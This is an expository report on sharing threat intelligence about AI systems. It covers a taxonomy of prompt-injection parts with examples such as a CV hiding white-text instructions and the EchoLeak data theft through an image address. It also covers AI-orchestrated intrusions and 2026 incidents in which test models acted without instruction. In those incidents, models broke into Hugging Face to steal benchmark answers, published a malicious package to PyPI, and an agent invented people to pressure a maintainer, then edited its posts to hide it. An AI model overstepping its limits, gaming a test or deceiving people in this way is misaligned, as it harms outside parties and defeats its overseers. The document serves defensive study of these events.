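Comparing prompts by meaning instead of wording helps with this. Software can convert each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and raise an alarm when a new prompt's list is close enough to that of a known attack. A STIX pattern can't measure closeness, so the producer would have to supply a rule in another detection language. The recipient would also need the same model for converting text into numbers, because different models produce different numbers for the same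 prompt.

### A record of a prompt's parts

McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, suggests recording what a prompt is built to do. McHugh writes that exploit developers describe a buffer overflow by its parts but a prompt injection by quoting it, so two analysts can't easily tell whether two injections are of the same kind. The proposed record has seven components. The example in the table is a job applicant who hides instructions for the employer's screening software in a CV.

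| Component | What it records | The CV |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The innocent-looking content around the instruction | The CV itself |
| Delivery vector | Whether the attacker addresses the model directly or plants the text for it to find | Indirect |
| Concealment | How the attacker hides the text from people, filters or the model's safety training | White text on a white page |
| Context-break | What makes the model treat the next words as a new instruction | A line implying that the screening task is over |
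| Privilege escalation | Whether the attack overcomes the model's refusals or misuses permissions it already has | Misuse of its permission to rank applicants |
| Payload | What the attacker wants done | Put this applicant first |
| Return channel | How results get back to the attacker | None needed |

The delivery vector and the return channel describe the prompt's surroundings, and the other five describe the prompt itself. A separate field records whether the instruction persists, for example in memory or in a configuration file. An attacker can write to memory directly or indirectly, so poisoned memory is recorded in this field rather than as a third kind of delivery.

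For the payload, McHugh distinguishes the attacker's intent, the words that express it, and what the product does in response. "Show current customer info" and "pull the active account record" share no words, but both request the same information from the same tool. An analyst who labels both by intent can find them with one search. A payload can also have several goals in sequence, such as listing the available tools and then reading files, so the record keeps them in order. This would capture part of what ATLAS leaves out about chains of tools.

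The record fits EchoLeak, a real vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The carrier was a long email that repeated its instructions under many different headings so that Copilot would be more likely to retrieve them. Copilot already had access to the data in its context, so the attack misused permissions and didn't have to overcome a refusal. The return channel was an image that the attack had Copilot display. The image's address carried the data out through one of Microsoft's own servers, so a defender watching for traffic to unfamiliar addresses would have seen nothing unusual.

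Some evidence suggests that structured labels help. McHugh cites work by Giarrusso and colleagues in which prompting GPT-5 with a classification of techniques raised its detection of jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training) from 65.9% to 78.0%. McHugh accepts that this supports labels in general, not these seven fields. A bigger worry is that analysts have to infer intent, the most useful label. They already disagree about which ATT&CK technique a written report describes, and they may well disagree more about the intent behind a disguised sentence.

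McHugh intends the record for analysts rather than as a data exchange format, and wants people to share it by mapping it to STIX 2.1 and TAXII. Most of that mapping would need an extension. STIX can represent the technique (as an attack pattern), text to match (as an indicator) and the malware that carries an injection, but it has no fields for concealment or a context-break. Cisco has proposed extending STIX and TAXII themselves to cover threats to AI. Either approach requires a choice between publishing an extension at once and waiting for the OASIS committee.

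### Hashes of model files, exact and approximate

Malicious model files are easier to put into a threat feed than malicious prompts. Some common model file formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the file, so an attacker can disguise a malicious file as a free model and upload it to a public repository. STIX has had fields for file hashes from the start, so a security company that finds such a file can publish its SHA-256 hash in an ordinary indicator, without an extension.

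To build on this, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), a review from the telecoms company Orange, outlines a knowledge base with indicators for each phase of an AI system's supply chain. It also discusses how to match new files to indicators that are similar but not identical. Exact hashes can't do this, because altering a model changes its hash, as it does for any other file.

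A similarity hash is designed so that similar files get similar hashes. One way to define similarity is to cut each file into blocks and compare the sets of blocks:

similarity = (blocks in both files) / (blocks in either file)

Suppose a malicious model has 1,000 distinct blocks and its author changes 10 of them to escape detection. The two versions share 990 blocks and contain 1,010 distinct blocks in total, so their similarity is 990 / 1,010, or 0.98. A similarity hash compresses each file so that software can estimate this score without having both files, which saves a lot of copying when a model takes up tens of gigabytes.

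Similarity hashing can cause false alarms when applied to models. An attacker who adds a few lines of code to a popular legitimate model produces a file almost identical to the original, so if a feed publishes the malicious copy's similarity hash, every company using the original will get an alarm. The method can also miss a match. A little further training may slightly change most of a model's weights, so few blocks stay the same even though the model behaves much as before. For code hidden in a model file, it would probably be better to hash the code separately from the weights.

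STIX can carry these hashes but can't compare them for similarity. Its suggested hash types include two designed for measuring similarity, SSDEEP and TLSH, but a STIX pattern can test only whether two such hashes are equal, not whether they are close. The recipient's own software has to do that comparison and choose the threshold.

### What organisations exchange

Existing threat intelligence tools already distribute the ATLAS catalogue. A collection that MISP users can load into their platforms includes ATLAS techniques, such as printing patterns on stickers or T-shirts to confuse a camera. ThreatQ, a commercial threat intelligence platform, imports the techniques and case studies as feeds. According to Tenzir's documentation, a common schema for security logs accepts ATLAS identifiers wherever it accepts ATT&CK ones. The schema also recommends recording which version of the matrix the identifiers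 come from, which would help with references like the one from ATLAS to TA0005.

A catalogue gives organisations terms for reporting attacks, but they still have to report them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) and 15 partners, including CrowdStrike, Intel and FS-ISAC, the financial industry's sharing centre, set up a system for capturing and sharing AI incidents. MITRE asked readers of the OpenClaw report to submit incidents there. The system's known output is new case studies, techniques and mitigations for ATLAS, which are useful for planning defences but can't be loaded into a firewall.

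The public databases that Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed are no substitute. The volunteer-run AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) listed 40 vulnerabilities and only 10 reports of concrete cases, none from 2024. The AI Incident Database is far larger, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but contributors fill in its optional fields inconsistently. The same habit left much of STIX unused. Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS more suitable for operational use than the general guidance from Google or the EU's cybersecurity agency, because it can go directly into existing feeds.

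Neither the Orange knowledge base nor McHugh's record is a running exchange. The channel and the vocabulary for reporting attacks on AI exist, but there is no large contributor, of the kind Automated Indicator Sharing depended on, that sees many malicious prompts or model files and is willing to send them. AI providers and model repositories are the obvious candidates, but the prompts they see belong to their customers, so the conflict between privacy and usefulness would arise with nearly every record.

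### An adversary in every definition

In release 2026.07 of ATLAS, the descriptions of all 16 tactics begin with the words "The adversary is". The adversary has goals such as gaining access, stealing data or avoiding detection, and either attacks an AI system or uses one to achieve them. Zenity contributed a case study of an adversary using an AI system, in which a backdoor called SesameOp received orders through OpenAI's Assistants API. The attackers used the API only to relay their orders, and because the malware's traffic went to a legitimate AI provider's address, it looked like any other customer's traffic.

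McHugh's record also assumes an attacker, because its labels depend on the attacker's intent. Indicators of prompt compromise and hashes of malicious models likewise assume that somebody wrote the prompt or tampered with the file. This design is sensible for the threats these tools address, because an attack on an AI system has an attacker by definition, and a record that left that person out would be less useful.

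The AI Incident Database records alleged harms and near-harms involving AI systems, whether or not there was an attacker. Its best-known entries include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. Its core fields record what happened, when, who deployed the system and who was harmed. None of them holds an address, an account or a hash, so another organisation can learn from an entry but can't use it to search its own network for the same agent.

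An agent that causes harm on its own initiative falls between the two. Suppose the manufacturer tells an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes the customer database. The logs would show an agent calling a tool and files disappearing, which matches Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation. If the manufacturer shares the record under that name, the other firms will look for whoever ordered the deletion.

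## Intrusions run by AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Intruders can also run AI agents themselves to attack computer networks, the kind of attack MITRE built ATT&CK to describe. In September 2025 Anthropic detected intruders using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002, assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it, and published the case in November.

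The targets included technology, financial and chemical companies and government bodies, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns: Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*. Some of the break-ins succeeded, and *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an Anthropic study (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), reports that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

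### What "80 to 90%" counts

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Mittelsteadt and colleagues repeat this figure as a share of "the operation", which doesn't specify what is measured. For example, suppose people spend 40 hours building the scaffold for an intrusion and the agent then runs for 10 hours. The agent runs 950 of the 1,000 commands, and people make 10 of the 20 decisions about whether to continue. The agent's share is then 95% of the commands, 50% of the decisions and 20% of the hours.

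MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, the ATT&CK entry for the campaign, lists 26 techniques and describes Claude Code as carrying out at least part of 22 of them. Outsiders can check this count. It comes to 85%, which is within Anthropic's range, though Anthropic may have counted something else. One of the 22 is the theft of data, where people reviewed and approved the agent's summary before anything left the network. That approval determined whether the victim lost its data, but it barely affects the percentage.

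The figure also comes only from Anthropic, whose two publications are the only sources MITRE's entry cites. Anthropic has the logs, so it is well placed to make the estimate, but nobody outside the company can repeat it. A high share is at least technically plausible. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite AISI tests from April 2026 in which two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, completed a simulated 32-step intrusion, although only against small, weakly defended networks.

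### Mapping 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarized what each account did, extracted the TTPs from the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering all 14 tactics of that version and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

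| ATT&CK v18 entry | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (whole tactic) | 84.4% |
| Develop Capabilities, T1587 | 69.0% |
| Obfuscated Files or Information, T1027 | 64.7% |
| Data from Local System, T1005 | 55.9% |
| Impair Defenses, T1562 | 54.9% |
| Lateral Movement (whole tactic) | 6.5% |

Most accounts used Claude to prepare an attack, usually by writing malware (560 accounts) or making it harder to detect. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (going from one machine to others inside a network). Intruders may move laterally more often than this, since Anthropic sees only what they ask Claude to do, not what they do by hand or with other tools.

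Two rows of the table were already out of date when the study appeared on 3 June. ATT&CK version 19 had split Defense Evasion and retired T1562 five weeks earlier, so a firm comparing its current data with the study's largest category has to reclassify the entries in that category first.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in any one makes the total zero. For example, a novice experimenting with a coding agent might end up with a working program that spreads by itself. With hypothetical scores of 0 for threat profile, 30 for the model's contribution and 25 for impact, multiplication gives 0 and addition gives 55. The sum measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict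 whether an attack will succeed. It would suit an agent that causes harm without anyone intending it, since multiplication would give that case a score of zero.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw a modest shift towards work inside networks. Use of Claude to look up accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

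Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The researchers call such use the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. They also write that lateral movement has one of the highest risk weights in their scoring, so the weighting may explain part of the difference.

The sample is also limited to Claude users whom Anthropic caught and whose accounts had enough detail to map. It can't include an intruder who runs an open-weight model on a private server.

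### What has no ATT&CK number

All 13,873 observations fitted an ATT&CK category. The method partly explains this, because the researchers first extracted tactics, techniques and procedures from the summaries and then looked for their ATT&CK numbers. Any other behaviour would not have been counted.

The number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score. Over the whole sample, the correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in risk (0.27 squared). GTG-1002, for example, had the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The number of techniques also varied little with skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used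 about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20.

Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score to its scaffold, which let the agent link many stages of an attack and choose its next step based on what it found. ATT&CK has no ID for an agent that orchestrates a whole attack, changes direction in real time, selects targets or acts without human involvement. The researchers want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing tactics, and Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE in June.

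A new technique number would fit these behaviours poorly. ATT&CK catalogues what intruders do to a system and why, so it has never numbered the way skilled human teams combine techniques and change plans partway through, as agents do. Whether a person or an agent chose a step is a property of that step, so ATT&CK could record it on the "uses" relationship, where it already records procedures.

### AI in versions 19 and 20

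MITRE had begun to respond before Anthropic's study came out. Version 19 of ATT&CK, released on 28 April 2026, included the GTG-1002 campaign and two techniques that involve AI. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), T1682, covers asking a language model to find and analyse public information about a target, and lists APT42 and Kimsuky as groups that have done so. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026), T1683, covers producing text, images, audio or video for uses such as impersonation and fraud. An older sub-technique, T1588.007, covers getting access to an AI tool.

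These entries will help AI providers more than victims. For both new techniques, MITRE notes that much of the activity takes place where the target can't see it, and advises defenders to look for related stages such as the first break-in. A provider can see the activity in its logs and use the technique numbers to report it in a standard way.

T1683 alone doesn't show that AI was used, because the technique also covers content that people wrote or bought. Its example from GTG-1002 also fits awkwardly, since the definition is mostly about deceiving people, while the example is the documentation Claude Code kept of its own progress, including the credentials it had collected.

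The campaign entry is also less complete than Anthropic's mapping, which lists 30 techniques to MITRE's 26. MITRE warns that a campaign entry lists only the techniques found in public reports, whereas Anthropic could consult its logs. Guru and colleagues name three techniques that MITRE's entry lacks: T1021.004, T1210 and T1560. The first two are forms of lateral movement. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense mentions lateral movement in its prose description of the campaign, but a program that reads only the technique numbers will find no lateral movement.

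Version 20 followed on 13 October. MITRE describes the additions as "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques, and they include the entry for prompt injection. The Enterprise catalogue grew by a net five techniques and four sub-techniques, some of which may be unrelated to AI.

The release also added a campaign entry for the breach of Mexican government systems, which researchers had uncovered by February 2026. People seem to have done more of the work in that breach than in GTG-1002. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* quotes Curtis Simpson of the security company Gambit Security as saying that the AI wrote thousands of reports on what a human operator should attack next. When Claude stopped helping, the attackers turned to ChatGPT.

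### Agentic offensive frameworks

GTG-1002 built its own scaffold, but a year later intruders could use one that others had written. Agentic offensive frameworks are programs that direct a language model through the stages of an attack. Their developers present them as tools for penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to find weak points, but criminals and spies can run them too. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) covers findings by the security companies CrowdStrike and Kaspersky that Chinese-linked hackers use two of these frameworks, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI.

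Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) called the result a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions. Two weeks later, Google's researchers wrote that hackers' use of AI had reached a "critical inflection point" (reported in Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to 'inflection point,' Google warns*). They described hackers moving from typing prompts by hand to deploying groups of agents, and cited a campaign that used a framework called Cairn against aerospace organisations.

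*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert CISA issued on 30 November, reports numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It uses the US government's term "super intelligence (SI) agents" for what most others call AI agents. CISA's central claim is that agentic offensive frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try a wider variety of attack paths, but do not change their TTPs or the weaknesses they target. On this view, defenders should continue with familiar measures, such as prompt updates, strong authentication and separated networks.

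*AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Swiss, Italian and German authorities gave similar warnings. The practitioners quoted in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) mostly agreed, but Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos thought the warning came late. If the FBI sees the same thing at three companies, he wants the fourth to hear about it in time to act.

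### Do agents change TTPs?

Mittelsteadt and colleagues, writing six months before the alert, expected agents' signatures to be harder to establish and shorter-lived. A signature works only if somebody has seen the attack before and it looks much the same the next time. An agent can write new code for each victim and change its approach when a step fails. It can also use the same legitimate tools as a company's own IT agents.

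Evidence from real intrusions supports CISA's side. The agency has responded to incidents itself, although it published no count and no comparison with earlier attacks. Guru and colleagues found that the most common techniques hardly changed over the year they studied, and that the median account used 16 techniques in both halves of that year. Trend Micro, a security company, investigated two groups that used AI agents against governments and financial organisations in Latin America. One worked in Spanish and the other in Portuguese, and they were probably separate, yet their tools and tactics were strikingly similar. If agents varied their methods as freely as Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect, two unconnected groups should have had less similar methods.

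The argument that signatures are becoming shorter-lived is best supported for code and commands. While running, PROMPTFLUX used a language model to rewrite its code, and LAMEHUG used one to produce its commands. MITRE cites LAMEHUG in its ATLAS technique *Generate Malicious Commands* and warns that such commands may be harder to detect because their signature keeps changing. On variation in tactics, Mittelsteadt and colleagues mainly argue from what agents could do.

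Much of the disagreement comes from the term TTPs, which covers three levels of detail: tactics, techniques and procedures. If an agent attacks the manufacturer and the two hundred firms it warned, and writes a different control program for each, defenders will find 201 file hashes and perhaps 201 ways of contacting a server. All of those ways may still fit one technique, Application Layer Protocol (T1071). In that case the techniques have stayed the same, as CISA says, but the procedures have changed, and a hash from one firm is useless at the next. A study that counts techniques can't detect the change in procedures. Researchers would have to compare the commands from many intrusions that used the same framework.

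CISA's own wording leaves room for change at a higher level too. If an attacker has three usable techniques at each of four stages, those 12 techniques allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 paths. A human team might try two or three paths before moving on to another victim, but an agent can keep trying more. Rules that detect single techniques will still work, but rules that expect techniques in a particular order may fail. For now, the evidence favours CISA on tactics and techniques, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues on the lower levels of Bianco's pyramid, where indicators were already short-lived.

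### Autonomy, tempo and model

Even if CISA is right, a list of techniques leaves out facts that a defender would want.

| | GTG-1002 | Mexican government breach |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent carried out most steps, and people stepped in at a few points | The AI wrote plans for a human operator |
| Tempo | Several targets at once, with separate records for each | No figure |
| Model | Claude, through Claude Code | Claude, then ChatGPT |

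The speed of an intrusion determines how long defenders have to react. An intruder who uses 12 techniques over three weeks and an agent that uses the same 12 in 36 minutes produce the same list of techniques, but only the first is slow enough for an analyst to read the alert after a weekend. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a finding by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, that the fastest quarter of attacks in 2025 stole data four times as fast as a year earlier. They present this as an early effect of AI, although the figure covers attacks in general.

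CISA itself advises defenders to watch for high-volume bursts of activity, which no technique number records. STIX handles this better than it handled the ten-minute rhythm, because a burst needs only a minimum count and a maximum time:

```text
[network-traffic:dst_port = 445] REPEATS 500 TIMES WITHIN 60 SECONDS
```

This matches 500 connections to Windows file sharing within a minute. A backup server might do the same every night, so each firm would have to adjust the threshold. An agent can also slow down to stay below it. A shared record needs no new field to show the tempo if the sender fills in the Observed Data object's first and last times for each step.

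The model matters because its provider can close the account and search for similar ones. Victims seldom know which model an intruder used, so the provider usually has to report it. The alert standard that Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose is meant to make such reports more consistent. A record should list every known model and version, with the steps each performed, because attackers may use several. The attackers in Mexico changed models partway through, and others divide the work between models from the start, so each provider may see only requests that look harmless. In one experiment that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, two models used together succeeded at malicious coding tasks 43% of the time, compared with 3% for either alone.

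Autonomy is the hardest of the three to record. MITRE records it for GTG-1002 only in free text, such as a comment that data collection went ahead without human direction, and software can't search or compare such comments reliably. A percentage would be easy to compare but would have the same problem as Anthropic's estimate. It would be more useful to label each step as performed by a person, by an agent with a person's approval, or by an agent alone, and to allow "unknown", since a victim's logs will often not show the difference. The record would also need to include who gave the agent its goal, because an agent can be working for someone even when it performs every step alone.

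## Agents acting without instruction, and plans for sharing such incidents, 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the public model repository, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an unidentified attacker using an unknown model. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a group of its own models, which had gone looking for the answers to a hacking test they were taking. ATT&CK and ATLAS both describe what an adversary does, but this incident had no adversary, because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

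### The summer's cases

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. OpenAI ran it with several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, after reducing their usual refusals of hacking requests. The models, which OpenAI describes as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and took them from its production database. According to Elastic, Hugging Face reported that these solutions, in five datasets, were the only customer content the models reached.

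OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Claude models broke into systems belonging to a total of three real organisations. Anthropic had asked each model to attack a fictional company to find a hidden piece of text, and had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. The test environment did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided it.

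The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** reasoned that publishing a booby-trapped software package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation and published the package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software.
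- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one. It stopped when it worked out that the target had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of their training.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a third set of cases on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise, directed at real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them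 look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's figure comes to about 0.004% of runs and AISI's to about 8%. Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten AISI runs with unsanctioned actions, or 21% of the 43 runs it took part in. Much of the gap between the two organisations' figures arises because Anthropic counted break-ins across a large and varied set of tests, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action on one hard exercise. A faulty prompt in some of AISI's runs also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. Neither figure estimates how often agents would take such actions in ordinary use.

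It is also unclear whether newer models behave better. Anthropic notes that only the newest of the three models involved stopped on its own, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not an experiment. In September, AISI reported the opposite trend for OpenAI's models. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (planting malicious code in software that others install) more often than earlier models did. AISI's evidence is stronger because it comes from an evaluation designed to measure this behavior.

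There were probably more cases. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google and Meta disclosed similar incidents, and that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands may have occurred over the summer.

### What other defenders received

A company that read these disclosures might reasonably ask what it could load into its own security tools.

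| Incident | Published for everyone | Given to particular organisations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Timeline with sample commands; advice to replace access tokens; fixed version of a software product | Flaw reports to the product's vendor; notices to owners of other services the models used |
| Anthropic's three cases | Narrative account; promise of a lightly redacted transcript of one run | Notices to the three victims; indicators to PyPI |
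| AISI's exercise | Summary and technical report | Notices to GitHub, the GitHub users whom the agents had approached, and other affected parties |

The first announcements by Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI contain no malicious addresses, file hashes or account names, so a firewall cannot use them.

The most usable result was a list of software flaws. OpenAI's models had found vulnerabilities in Artifactory, a product that many companies use to manage software packages, and OpenAI reported them to its maker, JFrog. The release notes for the corrected version list eight entries credited to OpenAI in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (Willison, 2026). Customers could check their version number against the notes and update. The existing system handled this part well because it was built to report flaws in products.

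Hugging Face's log of the intrusion held over 17,000 events. The company used a language model to reconstruct the sequence and extract indicators in hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Hugging Face published on 27 July, gives representative examples of the commands. Elastic then matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules that its customers could already switch on. Software can run these rules, unlike the written account, but matching them to a known attack afterwards doesn't prove they would have raised the alarm in time.

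The package in Anthropic's incident stayed on PyPI for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then stole and used. Anthropic gave PyPI the relevant indicators, but its announcement doesn't name the package, so the owners of the other 14 systems couldn't have used the announcement to check whether they were affected. PyPI may have warned them privately.

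In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The account names would have been good indicators while the accounts existed. AISI worked with GitHub to remove the messages and accounts, which protected more people than publishing the names would have.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) came out on 26 August with a technical report and a separate investigation by METR. The report and the investigation appeared more than five weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, which was too late to help anyone who needed to search a network in July.

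### The definition of a control incident

In May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of AI incidents in *AI Incident Management*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the first, AI is the object of an attack, such as the poisoning of its training data. In the second, AI is the subject, and its use or failure causes harm. The second category was very broad, covering both a state's hackers who use an AI provider's accounts and a chatbot that invents facts.

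The agencies' October guidance picks out a narrower group. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and CISA, is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines an "SI control incident" by three conditions:

1. One or more agents take significant actions.
2. Neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agents to take them.
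3. The actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures with which the operator limits the task or keeps people in charge. These may be explicit or implicit.

Unlike the working definition from May, this definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An agent that tries to access something it was told to leave alone, but is blocked, would normally count as a near-miss.

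The guidance distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, though one event can be both.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's agent steals a company's data | Yes | No, because the intruders set the goal |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent send out files | Yes | No, because the hidden text counts as an instruction |
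| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face's database | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment that its operator didn't authorise | Not necessarily | Yes |

The second row follows from a footnote. The agencies count actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so they don't treat them as the main cause of a control incident. This keeps the categories separate, since ATLAS already has names for what the attacker did. But an investigator has to establish where an instruction came from before classifying the event, and an agent's logs may not record that.

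Victims are even less able to tell whether an agent acted without instruction. On 16 July Hugging Face could see commands, stolen credentials and a server directing the agent, but it would have seen the same things if criminals had been in charge. Only OpenAI could clarify whether they were. A shared record therefore has to allow "unknown" in this field and a later correction. In STIX, Hugging Face could revise its own Incident object a week later, and OpenAI could publish a second one linked to it. The draft incident suite already allows for an event without an attacker.

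The wording is hard to apply to several cases from the summer. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden text, and AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people, so on a strict reading neither operator had imposed a limit. The word "implicit" covers both cases, since anyone running a simulation expects the attack to stay inside it, but it also lets a company argue that an embarrassing event broke no limit. "Significant" is just as open to interpretation. The agencies leave a common severity scale to future work and meanwhile advise each organisation to set its own criteria and scores.

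AISI's agents raise a problem that the definition doesn't settle. If one agent leaves a message suggesting a forbidden action and a second agent carries it out, an investigator could call the first agent an adversarial source and so count the second agent's action as instructed. It seems more sensible to treat both agents as part of one control incident, because no person wanted either action and the definition allows for more than one agent.

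Three of the ten practices in the guidance concern reporting, namely coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Another is for organisations to set up a channel where outsiders can report that an agent has reached them. Even if such channels had been common in July, Hugging Face would not have known which company to contact.

### The Agent Security Alert Standard

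Some weeks before the July incidents, Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed a standard for the alerts that AI companies publish when they catch an agent carrying out an attack. They found existing alerts inconsistent and slow. Some list tactics, techniques and procedures systematically, while others scatter them through a narrative. Many name a product, such as Gemini or Claude Code, without giving the model version. Companies also choose which "partners" to warn before publication, so everyone else learns of the threat later.

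An alert under the standard would begin with what NIST already recommends for any threat bulletin: affected platforms, estimated impact, severity, possible mitigations and references. It would then add:

- the exact models and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) used in the attack
- the scaffold, and how the attacker got round the model's refusals
- whether the attack used swarms of agents or hijacked other people's
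- the degree of automation

Each alert would have a human-readable version and a machine-readable one. The standard would also define terms like "AI agent" and set expectations for how quickly companies publish.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues follow Bianco's pyramid and rank the indicators in an alert by how hard they expect each one to be for an agent to change.

| Priority | Indicator | Reason |
|---|---|---|
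| Main focus | TTPs | Costly to change, and some steps are unavoidable if the attack is to succeed |
| High | The tools an agent calls, and in what pattern | Only so many tools suit a given attack, and a compromised network offers few |
| Include, though the field is young | Chains of activity, called indicators of behaviour | An attacker has to change the logic of the attack to change them |
| Low | File hashes, IP addresses, domain names | Easy to replace; CrowdStrike found that 79% of attacks detected in 2025 used no malware |

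The ranking of tool use is based on early research into whether agents can be detected from their traffic. The Hugging Face intrusion supports the ranking of addresses. The agent worked from many short-lived sandboxes and kept moving its control server between public services, so a list of its addresses would have gone out of date almost immediately, and blocking them might have cut companies off from services they use.

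The other two incidents support the pyramid's ranking less well. A package name let PyPI clean up and a set of account names let GitHub do the same, though both kinds of indicator rank near the bottom. Mittelsteadt and colleagues keep low-level indicators in the standard partly because they speed up this kind of repair. Someone who followed the ranking too literally might leave them out of an alert.

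The proposal also predates the October definitions and deals with agents that attack. It would record the degree of automation, but it has no separate field for who ordered the attack, if anyone did. A fully automated intrusion by a spy service and an unprompted one by a test model could produce the same alert. Adding a field with three values (instructed, uninstructed, unknown) would solve this.

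For now the standard is a list of recommended contents, not a schema that a program could check. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want an industry group to write it quickly, and suggest the Agentic AI Foundation, which already oversees the Model Context Protocol. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, is their second choice because its membership is small and entirely American. An established standards body could take over later.

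### The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

Alerts describe attacks that one company has already understood. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE) to find attacks that attackers split across several models and servers, so no single company can see the whole attack.

ACE's members would be the companies best placed to see parts of such an attack, including large and small AI developers and cloud providers from many countries. Members would lead the exchange, following the model of the Global Signal Exchange for fraud. ACE would collect their signals, warn those affected, and eventually coordinate action such as shutting down an attacker's servers. It would have a duty to the public, unlike existing sharing centres, which protect their own members first.

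ACE would also collect raw data instead of finished indicators. Mittelsteadt and colleagues model this on CRISP, a programme in which North American electric utilities install a device that sends raw network data to a central team in near real time. CRISP covers about 70% of that electricity market. ACE could place similar sensors where customers' requests enter an AI provider's systems and watch for unusual chains of tool calls. In STIX terms, members would mostly send observed data, and ACE would turn it into indicators.

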